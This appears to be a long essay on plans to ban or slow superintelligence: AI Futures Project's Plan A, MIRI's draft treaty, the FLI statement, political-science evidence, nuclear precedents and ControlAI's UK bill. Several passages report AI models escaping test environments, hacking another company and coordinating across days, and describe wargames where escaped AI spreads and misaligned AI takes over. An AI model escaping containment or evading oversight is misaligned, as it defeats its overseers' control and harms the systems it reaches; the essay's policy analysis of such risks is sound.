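
*AI 2040: Plan A* is a story with technical supplements. In the post announcing it, *AI 2040* (2026), the AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, though one "plausible enough to aim for". In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the next president offers China a deal.

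The first step is to control the chips. Both governments send inspectors to the few companies that design and make them, trace existing chips through customer records, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

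The two countries would then let AI advance at an agreed pace, with several companies sharing their research openly. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on safety. Superintelligence would follow in about 2040, or later if the problems remained. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo explained why the deal must also be reversible. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed the two countries would race much faster than before. The plan would therefore put some new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Another option is to give the rival a switch that disables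 them.

Kokotajlo's team considered a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S, and decided against it mainly because it expects the international agreement behind it to break down. Astral Codex Ten gives the examples of the last START treaty, which expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. Kokotajlo also thinks that if the open projects stopped completely, a secret one would eventually overtake them, and that a slowdown would let people enjoy the benefits of AI in the meantime. He told 80,000 Hours that he might prefer a shutdown if he became convinced that countries could keep a deal for decades.

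MIRI disagrees on this point, though the two groups are close, and Scher and colleagues thank Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen for comments on their draft. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes a response from MIRI's Nate Soares. Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written, because people working with AI on safety would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks trying it might produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to shut everything down.

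The AI Futures Project puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. He thinks the least likely part is the requirement that AI companies publish all their research. The chance of Plan A happening is low, but estimating it would make little sense if the plan were purely an illustration. Kokotajlo also supports smaller measures now, including chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and a rule that AI companies spend most of their computing power on customers instead of research. So Plan A is a worked example of the deal, offered alongside a modest programme for the present.

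### Why a finished text is useful

Someone who thinks a ban on superintelligence is impossible can ask how anyone would define it, or how rivals would check on each other. Once a full text exists, the sceptic has to say which part of it fails, perhaps because 120 days is too short to find the chips, or because inspectors cannot tell training from other work. Engineers and arms control specialists can investigate those claims. One sound design would also be enough to refute the general claim that nobody could design a ban.

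The drafts have also improved under criticism. MIRI replaced a 15-member council with one that gives both leading powers a veto, and added the staged path. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now wishes Plan A had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it, as Aguirre had proposed. He changed his mind mostly because of readers' feedback. He said China would take the talks more seriously if the Americans had already made sacrifices at home, and the rules would do some good even if the talks failed or a breakthrough came early. Critics could question the order of events because Plan A spelled one out, which a one-sentence statement would not do.

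The remaining argument is about timing, and Milton Friedman made the same one about crises. The interviewer asked Kokotajlo why anyone should write a plan when arms control has developed piecemeal over decades, and he quoted the saying that "Plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". He expects governments to muddle through whatever happens, and thinks they will do so better if somebody has already worked through the options.

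His team has some evidence about how that might go from about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems in the months before companies automate AI research. Players who start as rivals often agree to shut everything down after a shock, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but usually too late. In about four of the games, governments had closed most data centres but were still working out the rules while an escaped AI moved between laptops and a secret project ran on smuggled chips. An agreement drafted in advance would save time in that position. According to the forum post *Total research transparency would be nice*, Plan A includes a stopgap deal that governments could make in a rush and then build into a full system. The games show how interested players imagine a crisis, which is weaker evidence than the behaviour of real presidents.

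Mowshowitz points out that the American government's response to Mythos, the powerful model Anthropic announced in April 2026, would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. Kokotajlo similarly says that advisers in Washington know what is possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has changed things.

### What the examples do not settle

MIRI's draft treaty requires governments to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s, but its own commentary suggests they may not be able to. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. On the same assumptions under which 16 chips would take two years to complete a forbidden run, a hidden cluster of 100 would take about four months. Scher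 and colleagues don't expect a model of that size to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, so hidden clusters matter mainly if the ban on research fails as well. But that ban would be the hardest part of the agreement for inspectors to check, because it covers what people think and write, which can't be counted like hardware.

A worked example can also go out of date, so a draft agreement would be ready for a crisis only if somebody kept it current. Scher and colleagues believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress could weaken it. It relies on limiting the training of new models because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable of doing much of the work of building a superintelligence. If existing models could do that work, governments would also have to monitor what people use them for, which would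 be more intrusive and might not be possible. By July 2026, as Kokotajlo discussed with 80,000 Hours, an OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. That does not show that the model could design its successor, but anyone using the draft now would have to re-examine the assumption about what existing models can do.

Plan A has a different weakness because it assumes its hardest political step. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States makes only good choices in the story, while every other country pursues its interests realistically. The story can therefore help show that China might accept an American offer, since China is behind and an enforced tie would suit it, but it cannot show that an American president would make one. The roughly ten exercises that started from Plan A have the same problem. They went much better on average than the others,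 but the organisers had told the players at the start that the two governments had informally agreed to try something like it. Some still went badly. In one, governments restricted computing power without seeing what companies were using it for, and researchers made little progress on safety. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed the same gap. One commenter praised its detail but thought it assumed that politicians would adopt the AI safety community's view of a race with China by 2028. The commenter asked why a government that feared AI companies would not simply take them over, which would be easier to explain to voters and has precedents in American law. Plan A depends partly on companies publishing all their research, which a state-owned company is unlikely to do.

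Specialists also need to know which parts of an example are proposals. Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped to improve Plan A before publication, complained that he could not always tell which parts the team wanted and which it had included for realism. This is a defect in a document meant to be corrected, since critics may attack details that nobody meant to recommend. Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the two. MIRI avoids the problem by keeping its treaty's articles separate from the commentary, although a treaty is much harder for most people to read.

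Showing that rivals could verify a ban does not give a reason to want one, so the example does not persuade people who reject its premise. The journalist Timothy Lee wrote that Plan A seemed so implausible that he did not know where to start, because he does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. Mowshowitz disagrees with him about superintelligence but accepts that anyone who doubts it is coming should oppose the plan.

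Ryan Greenblatt, one of Plan A's six authors, concedes that the plan is unlikely to happen. He thinks it is worth pushing for because even a partial or badly executed version would help, mostly through verification and openness about research. MIRI cannot claim the same for its agreement, because training limits without the research ban would weaken every year, and a ban without China would last only months.

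Most people will never study either text closely enough to judge this. A commenter in the forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* could not see who such scenarios are for, because the stranger parts would put off the politicians who might act on them. Mowshowitz expected most of the discussion to shrink to a few ideas, mainly that countries should slow AI down, make a deal with China and monitor the world's computing power.

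## The case that the plans work by changing what politicians will consider

Most people will take only a few ideas from a long plan, but those may be enough to have an effect. A proposal that no government adopts can still change what politicians are willing to discuss, or give them something to use years later. Think tanks and political scientists described how this might happen long before anyone wrote a plan to ban superintelligence, but their accounts differ on how much detail a proposal needs.

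### Moving the window from outside

The people who developed the Overton window did not expect politicians to move it. Joseph Lehman, president of the Mackinac Center, wrote in 2010 that politicians mostly react to what voters already accept. He said social change comes first, then political change, then new laws, though a few leaders can shift the window by themselves. The Mackinac Center advises people with ideas outside the window to build public support, because politicians will be hard to convince without it. ControlAI went straight to the politicians, and Alfour rejects this way of thinking altogether.

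The centre's standard example is schooling in Michigan. According to Russell (2006), a politician there in the 1980s could safely propose small changes to the rules on home schooling, but not charter schools, which receive public money but run themselves. As parents heard about alternatives that worked elsewhere, charter schools became acceptable and then well established, and proposing to remove the new choices became risky. Russell, a former intern at the centre, shows that opinion can change a lot, but not that the centre caused the change. The change also took ten years or more, and a campaign against superintelligence may have less time.

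Lehman's own examples are less encouraging for people who want a long ban. He cites the American prohibition of alcohol, which a social movement was strong enough to pass but not to sustain. It lasted from 1920 to 1933, and ControlAI wants its ban to last longer. Lehman also considered the 2010 health care law outside the window, and wrote that that year's elections would show whether voters would punish the politicians who passed it. Democrats did lose the House of Representatives that November, but Republicans failed to repeal the law in 2017. Politicians who act ahead of opinion can evidently lose their seats and still leave behind a policy that voters come to accept.

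On this account, a proposal needs little technical detail. Russell recommends research, teaching and "creating a vision for how things could be done", so voters should be able to picture the policy and see why someone would want it. Aguirre's essay helps them do this, but the articles of MIRI's treaty do not, since few voters will ever form an opinion about a threshold of 16 chips.

### Having a solution ready

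John Kingdon, an American political scientist, published a different account in 1984, based on interviews with people in and around the federal government. He described problems, solutions and politics as three streams that mostly flow separately. Policy changes when they meet, perhaps after a disaster or an election, in what he called a policy window. Unlike Overton's window, which is a range of policies, Kingdon's is a short period of time.

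Politicians can become interested in a problem within days, but experts and officials take years to agree on an answer. Policy & Politics' *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018) advises advocates to write a solution before looking for a problem to attach it to, because by the time people are paying attention it is too late to start. Kingdon, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, thought successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Meanwhile, they "soften up" the specialists by circulating the idea until it stops sounding strange.

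This gives campaigners a reason to write a long document. According to Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, a proposal does better if it looks technically feasible, costs a reasonable amount, fits decision-makers' values and appeals to the public. An official can't judge feasibility or cost from a sentence. *Three habits* describes the softening up as slow work in Washington, while smaller governments can often import a ready-made policy and adapt it. A minister in London could in principle borrow a text that MIRI wrote with Washington and Beijing in mind.

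Kingdon's account is hard to test, because after any reform someone can say a policy window opened. Cairney (2017), a political scientist at the University of Stirling, thinks its flexibility makes it popular but is also its main weakness, and complains that most scholars apply it superficially. The account also gives campaigners less reason for hope than it seems to. Most windows close before anyone uses them, and when one stays open, officials can choose among all the available solutions. After an AI disaster, a ban would compete with safety testing, export controls and nationalisation, some of which officials already know how to carry out.

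### Whether a radical group helps a moderate one

People who want modest AI rules sometimes hope that campaigners for a ban will make them look reasonable. Sociologists call this the positive radical flank effect. When radicals instead discredit the whole movement, sociologists call it the negative radical flank effect. It is hard to tell from historical cases which is more common. A group may turn to extreme tactics because the moderates are winning, and anyone comparing movements afterwards could wrongly credit the radicals with the moderates' success.

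Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and a preregistered one on climate change. Each participant read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's aims and, separately, its tactics.

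In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating and using animals. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, doused delivery trucks with blood and entrails and, in some cases, advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either marched or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

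Participants then said how much they supported the moderate group. The two experiments used different scales.

| What the other group was like | Support for the moderates: animal rights | Support for the moderates: climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

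Radical tactics raised support for the moderates in both experiments, but only by about a seventh of a standard deviation. The effect seems to have worked by contrast, because participants who had read about stone-throwing saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. Radical aims made no detectable difference to support in either experiment. In the animal rights experiment, they led people to identify somewhat more with the moderates and to think that others approved of the moderates' aims, but neither result appeared in the larger climate experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats actions as better evidence than mission statements.

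The groups campaigning for a ban on superintelligence mostly pursue a radical aim with peaceful tactics, such as writing papers, briefing lawmakers and collecting signatures (the second row of the table). Judging by these experiments, they would do little to help moderates and might do themselves harm. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals, a bigger drop than radical tactics caused.

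There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Simpson and colleagues point out that participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast between them more likely. A voter who hears about a ban in March and a testing requirement in October may attribute both to the same movement, especially if the industry encourages that. The participants were also members of the public, while the Overton argument is about politicians, who follow each group's demands more closely than most voters do.

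Other experiments support this only in part. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about protests, one over sustainable catering at a British university (485 participants) and one against fracking in the United States (455). A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British study, but in the American one it only reduced support for the radicals. In six earlier experiments with Chloe Kovacheff, summarised by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Willer and Feinberg found that extreme protest made people identify less with the cause.

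A campaign that relied on the radical flank effect would not need a detailed plan. It might even avoid detail, since the licences and safety inspections in *A Narrow Path* make a ban look more like ordinary regulation and so weaken the contrast with moderate proposals.

### What moves people on AI

The recent studies of messages about AI test how people respond to the reasons campaigners give, but not whether hearing a demand for a ban makes people more willing to accept milder rules.

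*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people. Threats to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in a story about extinction. This is awkward for MIRI and ControlAI, whose case for a ban rests on extinction.

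The research firm Engagious got a more encouraging result in the summer of 2026, although not from a controlled experiment. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Between rounds, the full story of the OpenAI model's escape from its test environment came out, including its attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story, and participants who had dismissed catastrophe as fearmongering began to take it seriously. Most of them had not heard of the incident.

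Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the risks sound like Hollywood, so the incident may not explain the whole result. But the result fits Kingdon's account better than Overton's, because a single event did within weeks what years of warnings had not. The participants supported specific measures, such as government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, and conservatives liked these better than "more regulation" in general. That is some evidence that detail helps with voters as well as officials, as long as they can picture it. None of the measures was a ban, though most of the conservative men who worried that American rules would not bind China supported a binding international agreement.

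For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Afterwards, the median attendee put the probability of existential risk from advanced AI at 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. These results give some support to Alfour's claim that the main obstacle is ignorance. But the attendees had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and Soares had a stake in the result.

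Polls that ask about a ban directly give results that seem to conflict. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of either-or choices. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But the polls asked about different policies. A ban on anything more powerful than today's AI is much wider than a ban on superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute's version included a safety condition, which makes it sound a lot like a standard.

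Public opinion could also affect governments by changing how they see their own interests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of rival states to show that joining a moratorium is in a state's own interest once losing control of AI looks bad enough. The paper argues that expert statements and polls are making that outcome look worse, but adds that concern among researchers and the public does not necessarily change policy.

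### The Statement on Superintelligence

The most prominent bare demand is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. In a single sentence, its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". A short preamble describes superintelligence as able to significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release defines it more loosely, as a system that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. AI could meet the looser definition years earlier, and the sentence itself doesn't specify which definition applies.

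More than 700 people had signed at launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the total later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. The political range was unusual, with signatures from both Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

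The organisers wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that people know something and know that others know it too. A congresswoman who privately fears superintelligence may keep quiet because she assumes her colleagues would think her odd. A private briefing would not change that, but a public list with Bannon and Rice on it might. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence on extinction had the same purpose, which its *Statement on AI Risk* describes in nearly the same words.

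In the forum post *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, Ishual and other organisers of a similar but separate statement explain why such texts leave out the means. They are answering researchers who agreed with the statement but would not sign it, many of whom wanted better wording or a mention of their own main concern. The organisers reply that each addition makes the text less acceptable to somebody else, and that any change would mean going back to everyone who had already signed. They also think experts can speak with authority about the danger but have no special authority to decide when a pause should begin. They advise people to publish their caveats separately, and say that anyone who thinks the statement does not capture their view has a good reason not to sign.

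Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought the omission was the whole problem. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball argued any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because without a powerful global body to enforce it, somebody would build superintelligence anyway. He objected most to the safety condition, since he couldn't see how research would continue in the meantime, and said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had asked for a permanent ban. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had signed and supposed the organisers had added the condition to win over people like Ball.

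The blogger Scott Alexander defended the vagueness, saying that people can show they care about something first and work out specific plans later. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, pointed out that campaigners against child labour called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out. That's true, but it misses part of Tegmark's point, which was that people can agree on the aim before they settle the rules. Ball's reply is stronger against the plans, which are supposed to work, than against a one-sentence statement.

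The two men continued the argument in a recorded debate, Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball said that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems people want, such as one that had solved the great open problems in mathematics. Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. He said a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, would require companies to show that a powerful system would not, for instance, help terrorists make a biological weapon or escape human control. Ball said that this amounted to a licensing system instead of a ban, and Tegmark agreed that he had the rules for other technologies in mind.

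So within a few minutes of someone asking how it would work, a call for prohibition had become a proposal for licensing. Licensing might have the same effect as prohibition if no company could meet the standard, but a politician who signed a call for one might not vote for the other. The signatories also disagree about whether the Statement calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely asked for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. An organiser has to leave that question open to get both signatures.

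Mowshowitz, who signed, thinks a demand can also do lasting damage if it is specific in the wrong way. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mowshowitz declined to sign it but was glad it existed, and now considers this a mistake. He says opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. If Mowshowitz is right, the letter had something like a negative radical flank effect, because it discredited people asking for less.

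The Statement has at least been useful to people writing longer proposals. A month after its launch, Scher and colleagues cited its tens of thousands of signatures in the introduction to their treaty as evidence that others also wanted a ban.

### What happened with nuclear weapons

Campaigners against nuclear weapons first tried a long document. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and doctors published a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which Costa Rica submitted to the United Nations. It had five phases, from taking weapons off alert to putting the nuclear material under international control, and an agency to verify each one. The drafters also included provisions for citizens to report violations and for protecting whistleblowers, as MIRI's team later did. They published a revised version in 2007, which Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted to the United Nations.

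Governments never negotiated over either text. The UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, called the draft a good point of departure in 2008, and the final document of the 2010 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty mentioned his proposal for talks on a convention. China and India, which both have nuclear weapons, voted for General Assembly resolutions calling for negotiations, but they risked little by doing so while the United States and Russia were refusing to take part. The model was an answer to the objection that nobody had thought abolition through, but the governments with the weapons had other reasons for keeping them.

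The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) started in 2007 with a convention of this kind as its goal. Within a few years, many of its campaigners had decided that waiting for the nuclear-armed states gave those states a veto. They began to ask for a simple prohibition that other countries could adopt on their own, and based their case on what a nuclear explosion does to people. In July 2017, after about four weeks of talks, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The negotiators finished quickly partly because they left much of the difficult work for later. Under the treaty, a "competent international authority" would verify that any nuclear-armed state that joined had destroyed its weapons, but members would choose that authority later.

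The treaty came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize. But all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks, none has joined since, and none has given up a warhead because of the treaty. Sweden voted for the text in 2017 but decided two years later not to sign, after an official inquiry criticised the treaty's unclear provisions and warned about the effect on Sweden's defence ties.

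The short text clearly did better at getting governments to act. It created law, while the long one remained a reference document. But the governments that acted had no nuclear weapons to give up, and the same approach would achieve less against superintelligence. If 122 countries without leading AI companies banned it, the companies trying to build it could carry on, and one success anywhere would defeat the ban's purpose. Scher and colleagues therefore centred their agreement on the United States and China.

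Superintelligence may be easier to ban than nuclear weapons in other respects. Nobody has it yet, so no government would have to give it up. Some countries that don't lead in AI also control equipment that the leaders need. The Netherlands, which cast the only vote against the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, is home to the company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. If such countries joined a ban, they could slow the leaders down, whereas Austria and Mexico, which championed the nuclear treaty, had no similar leverage over the nuclear powers. But withholding the machines would require export rules and inspections, the sort of detail that the nuclear campaigners left out.

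The other difficulty is that twenty years passed between the model convention and the prohibition treaty, which is longer than ControlAI's slowest forecast for the arrival of superintelligence.

### Whether it is honest to ask for what one does not expect

A campaigner who publishes a plan for its effect on the debate can look insincere. *The myth of the Overton Window*, a post in the American politics newsletter Slow Boring, accepts Overton's original idea that it is fine to argue for policies that are currently unpopular. It objects to what it calls the "Mutant Overton Window", the belief that activists do useful work by backing extreme and unsound ideas for tactical reasons. The post argues that people should back good ideas and that, since nobody thinks their own ideas are the bad ones, donors should demand more rigour from the groups they fund.

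This objection does not apply to somebody who believes in the proposal but doubts that it will pass. A campaigner who expects to lose is no more dishonest than a candidate running in the other party's safe seat. Scher and colleagues say openly that no government will adopt their agreement tomorrow, and Kokotajlo has been just as open about Plan A. Russell describes Overton's approach as partly a way to stay honest, because a think tank that aims to change opinion can "follow its ideals" instead of asking only for what is currently possible.

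The radical flank effect creates a stronger temptation to mislead. Someone who wanted only safety testing could call for a total ban to make testing look moderate, which would mislead everyone who took the call seriously. A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, discussed this in reply to a post by a forum user, Buck. The volunteer thinks a radical group may prepare an audience for moderate persuasion, but denies that this is the motive, writing "of course I express my real position". The volunteer takes the effect only as reassurance that the campaign will do less harm if its position turns out to be wrong. That reassurance may be misplaced, since radical aims did little for the moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments.

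The longer documents better meet Slow Boring's demand for rigour. An engineer can check whether inspectors could find a cluster of 100 chips, and may find that Scher and colleagues are wrong about it. Nobody can check a one-sentence demand this way, and its signatories may honestly mean different things by it. Readers who see Russell's name on a call for a prohibition will probably assume he wants one, although he says he is asking for safety measures. He has explained this publicly, as Ishual's group recommends, but far fewer people will read the explanation than the headline.

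Proponents who admit that their plan is unlikely to happen may also weaken it, because they give senators a good excuse to wait for something else. ControlAI avoids this by telling lawmakers that the policy is necessary and asking each of them for a step they can take now, so no one has to estimate the odds of the whole plan.

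## What happened when the plans reached lawmakers

ControlAI began by asking British lawmakers for a meeting and a signature. About 21 months later, one of those lawmakers introduced a ControlAI-drafted bill in the House of Commons, and the government declined to support it the same day. Two weeks later, two American legislators unveiled their own bill. By the end of November 2026, the British prime minister was warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but he proposed international guardrails instead of a ban. People disagree about how much of this the campaign caused, because over the summer AI agents had also been breaking into computers that their developers never meant them to reach.

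### Briefings, signatures and an amendment

ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in November 2024 by its own account, or in December according to lgonza and a co-author, who assessed the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum. About three advisers, who started without contacts in Parliament, did the work and asked each person they met to sign a short statement. Signatories agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that Britain should introduce the binding regulation it had promised for the most powerful AI systems, but they do not commit to a ban.

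The total rose from more than 20 after three months to over 100 in December 2025, when, according to California Insider, Miotti told a reporter that more were joining every week. It reached 112 by February 2026 and 125 by 5 May. Some people in the governing party already wanted to go further. A contributor to the Labour news site LabourList called for a law making it illegal to pursue superintelligence, and complained that the AI bill was more than a year late (*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025).

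Ministers acknowledged the danger but did little new about it. In a written answer of 3 December 2025, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan accepted that the government must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously. He pointed to the AI Security Institute, whose role was to gather evidence about the risks.

The House of Lords held two debates the following month. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable. He cited a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked whether ministers would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence.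 He thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, began with what AI could do for science, public services and the economy (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Peers do not vote after such debates.

The campaign's first attempt at legislation came on 18 March 2026, when the MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped with the wording, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored the amendment. It would give ministers a last-resort power to order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. Ministers would also have to report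 on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence.

ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the amendment could give superintelligence its first legal definition, as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The amendment would not stop anyone from building such a system. But its sponsors had chosen to amend a bill that the government wanted to pass, which gave their text a better chance of becoming law than a bill of their own.

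### How the British bill works

ControlAI completed a draft of a separate bill in May 2026. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write it.

ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, evade or overpower the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A court could apply this definition without measuring intelligence. It would be very hard to prove in a trial that a system met ControlAI's usual standard, which is being more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

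It is an offence to work intentionally to develop such a system, or to recklessly disregard the risk of developing one. Deploying or operating one is a separate offence. Developers cannot defend an intentional attempt by showing that they hoped to do good or were following a voluntary code for managing the risk. Following the kind of responsible scaling policy that Miotti and Wasil criticised in 2023 would therefore not be a defence.

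Recklessness is probably the more important half of the offence, since few companies would say they aim to build a system that could overpower the British state. If a developer's work materially improves certain dangerous skills, the court presumes there was a substantial risk. Prosecutors must still show that a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have acted differently.

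Those skills are one of three kinds of precursor in the draft, each with its own rules.

| Precursor | What ministers must put on the list | Main rule | Heaviest penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Compute, meaning the capacity of specialised AI chips | Designated suppliers keep a register of customers and make regular returns | Civil penalty in proportion to the failure |
| Skill | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid improving these skills | Fine at a level that ministers choose |
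| Accelerant | Using AI to automate AI research | Nobody may pursue it intentionally | Life imprisonment |

A person who tries to automate AI research would therefore face the same maximum sentence as one who tries to build a superintelligence. For a company, a court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the offence ended. The court would also have to confiscate the model's weights, data, code and hardware, and order them destroyed unless investigators needed them as evidence.

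ControlAI's draft leaves much of the detail to the home secretary, who would write the lists of precursors and the precautions that developers must take. Until those regulations exist, the precursor rules have little content. The draft gives the home secretary six months to set up schemes for whistleblowers and for companies that report their own accidents, but sets no deadline for the lists or the precautions. A home secretary who disliked the Act could therefore leave much of it unimplemented, at least until somebody went to court. Most of the regulations would take effect unless Parliament voted to annul them, so MPs would seldom debate them.

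The Act would give the home secretary strong powers. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a company's AI without letting its staff watch. If an AI system's dangerous skills were approaching a level that threatened national security, the home secretary could order the company to stop the work for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no law.

The home secretary must also try to secure a worldwide ban. That means holding a ministerial meeting with other countries at least every six months, reporting to Parliament each year on the negotiations, and preparing and rehearsing plans for the arrival of a superintelligence anywhere. The legal duty is to seek a treaty, so a home secretary who held all the meetings but failed to secure one would still have obeyed the law.

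The law covers a project if a substantial part of its technical, computing or organisational work takes place in the United Kingdom. Work done entirely abroad is not an offence by itself. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, might therefore be covered even for a model trained on computers abroad, while an American company could continue work done entirely in California.

ControlAI published the bill on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced it. The main parts that MLex lists match the May draft: a ban on development, controls on precursors and a British lead in negotiating an international agreement.

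### The government's answer

Sobel wrote on the news site PoliticsHome in July that the bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP about ten minutes to argue for a new law. The UK Parliament (2026) agenda for 8 September lists the motion between ministerial statements and a debate on the health service.

By then ministers were already dealing with the subject. Several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July, and on 4 September the Commons science committee asked Narayan for an explanation in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Narayan, who was now minister for AI and attended Cabinet, replied to Parliament as a whole on 7 September with a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He wrote that over the summer AI agents had broken out of an isolated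 test environment and reached real systems, and that in one case hundreds of them had coordinated over several days. The AI Security Institute had caused one of the incidents.

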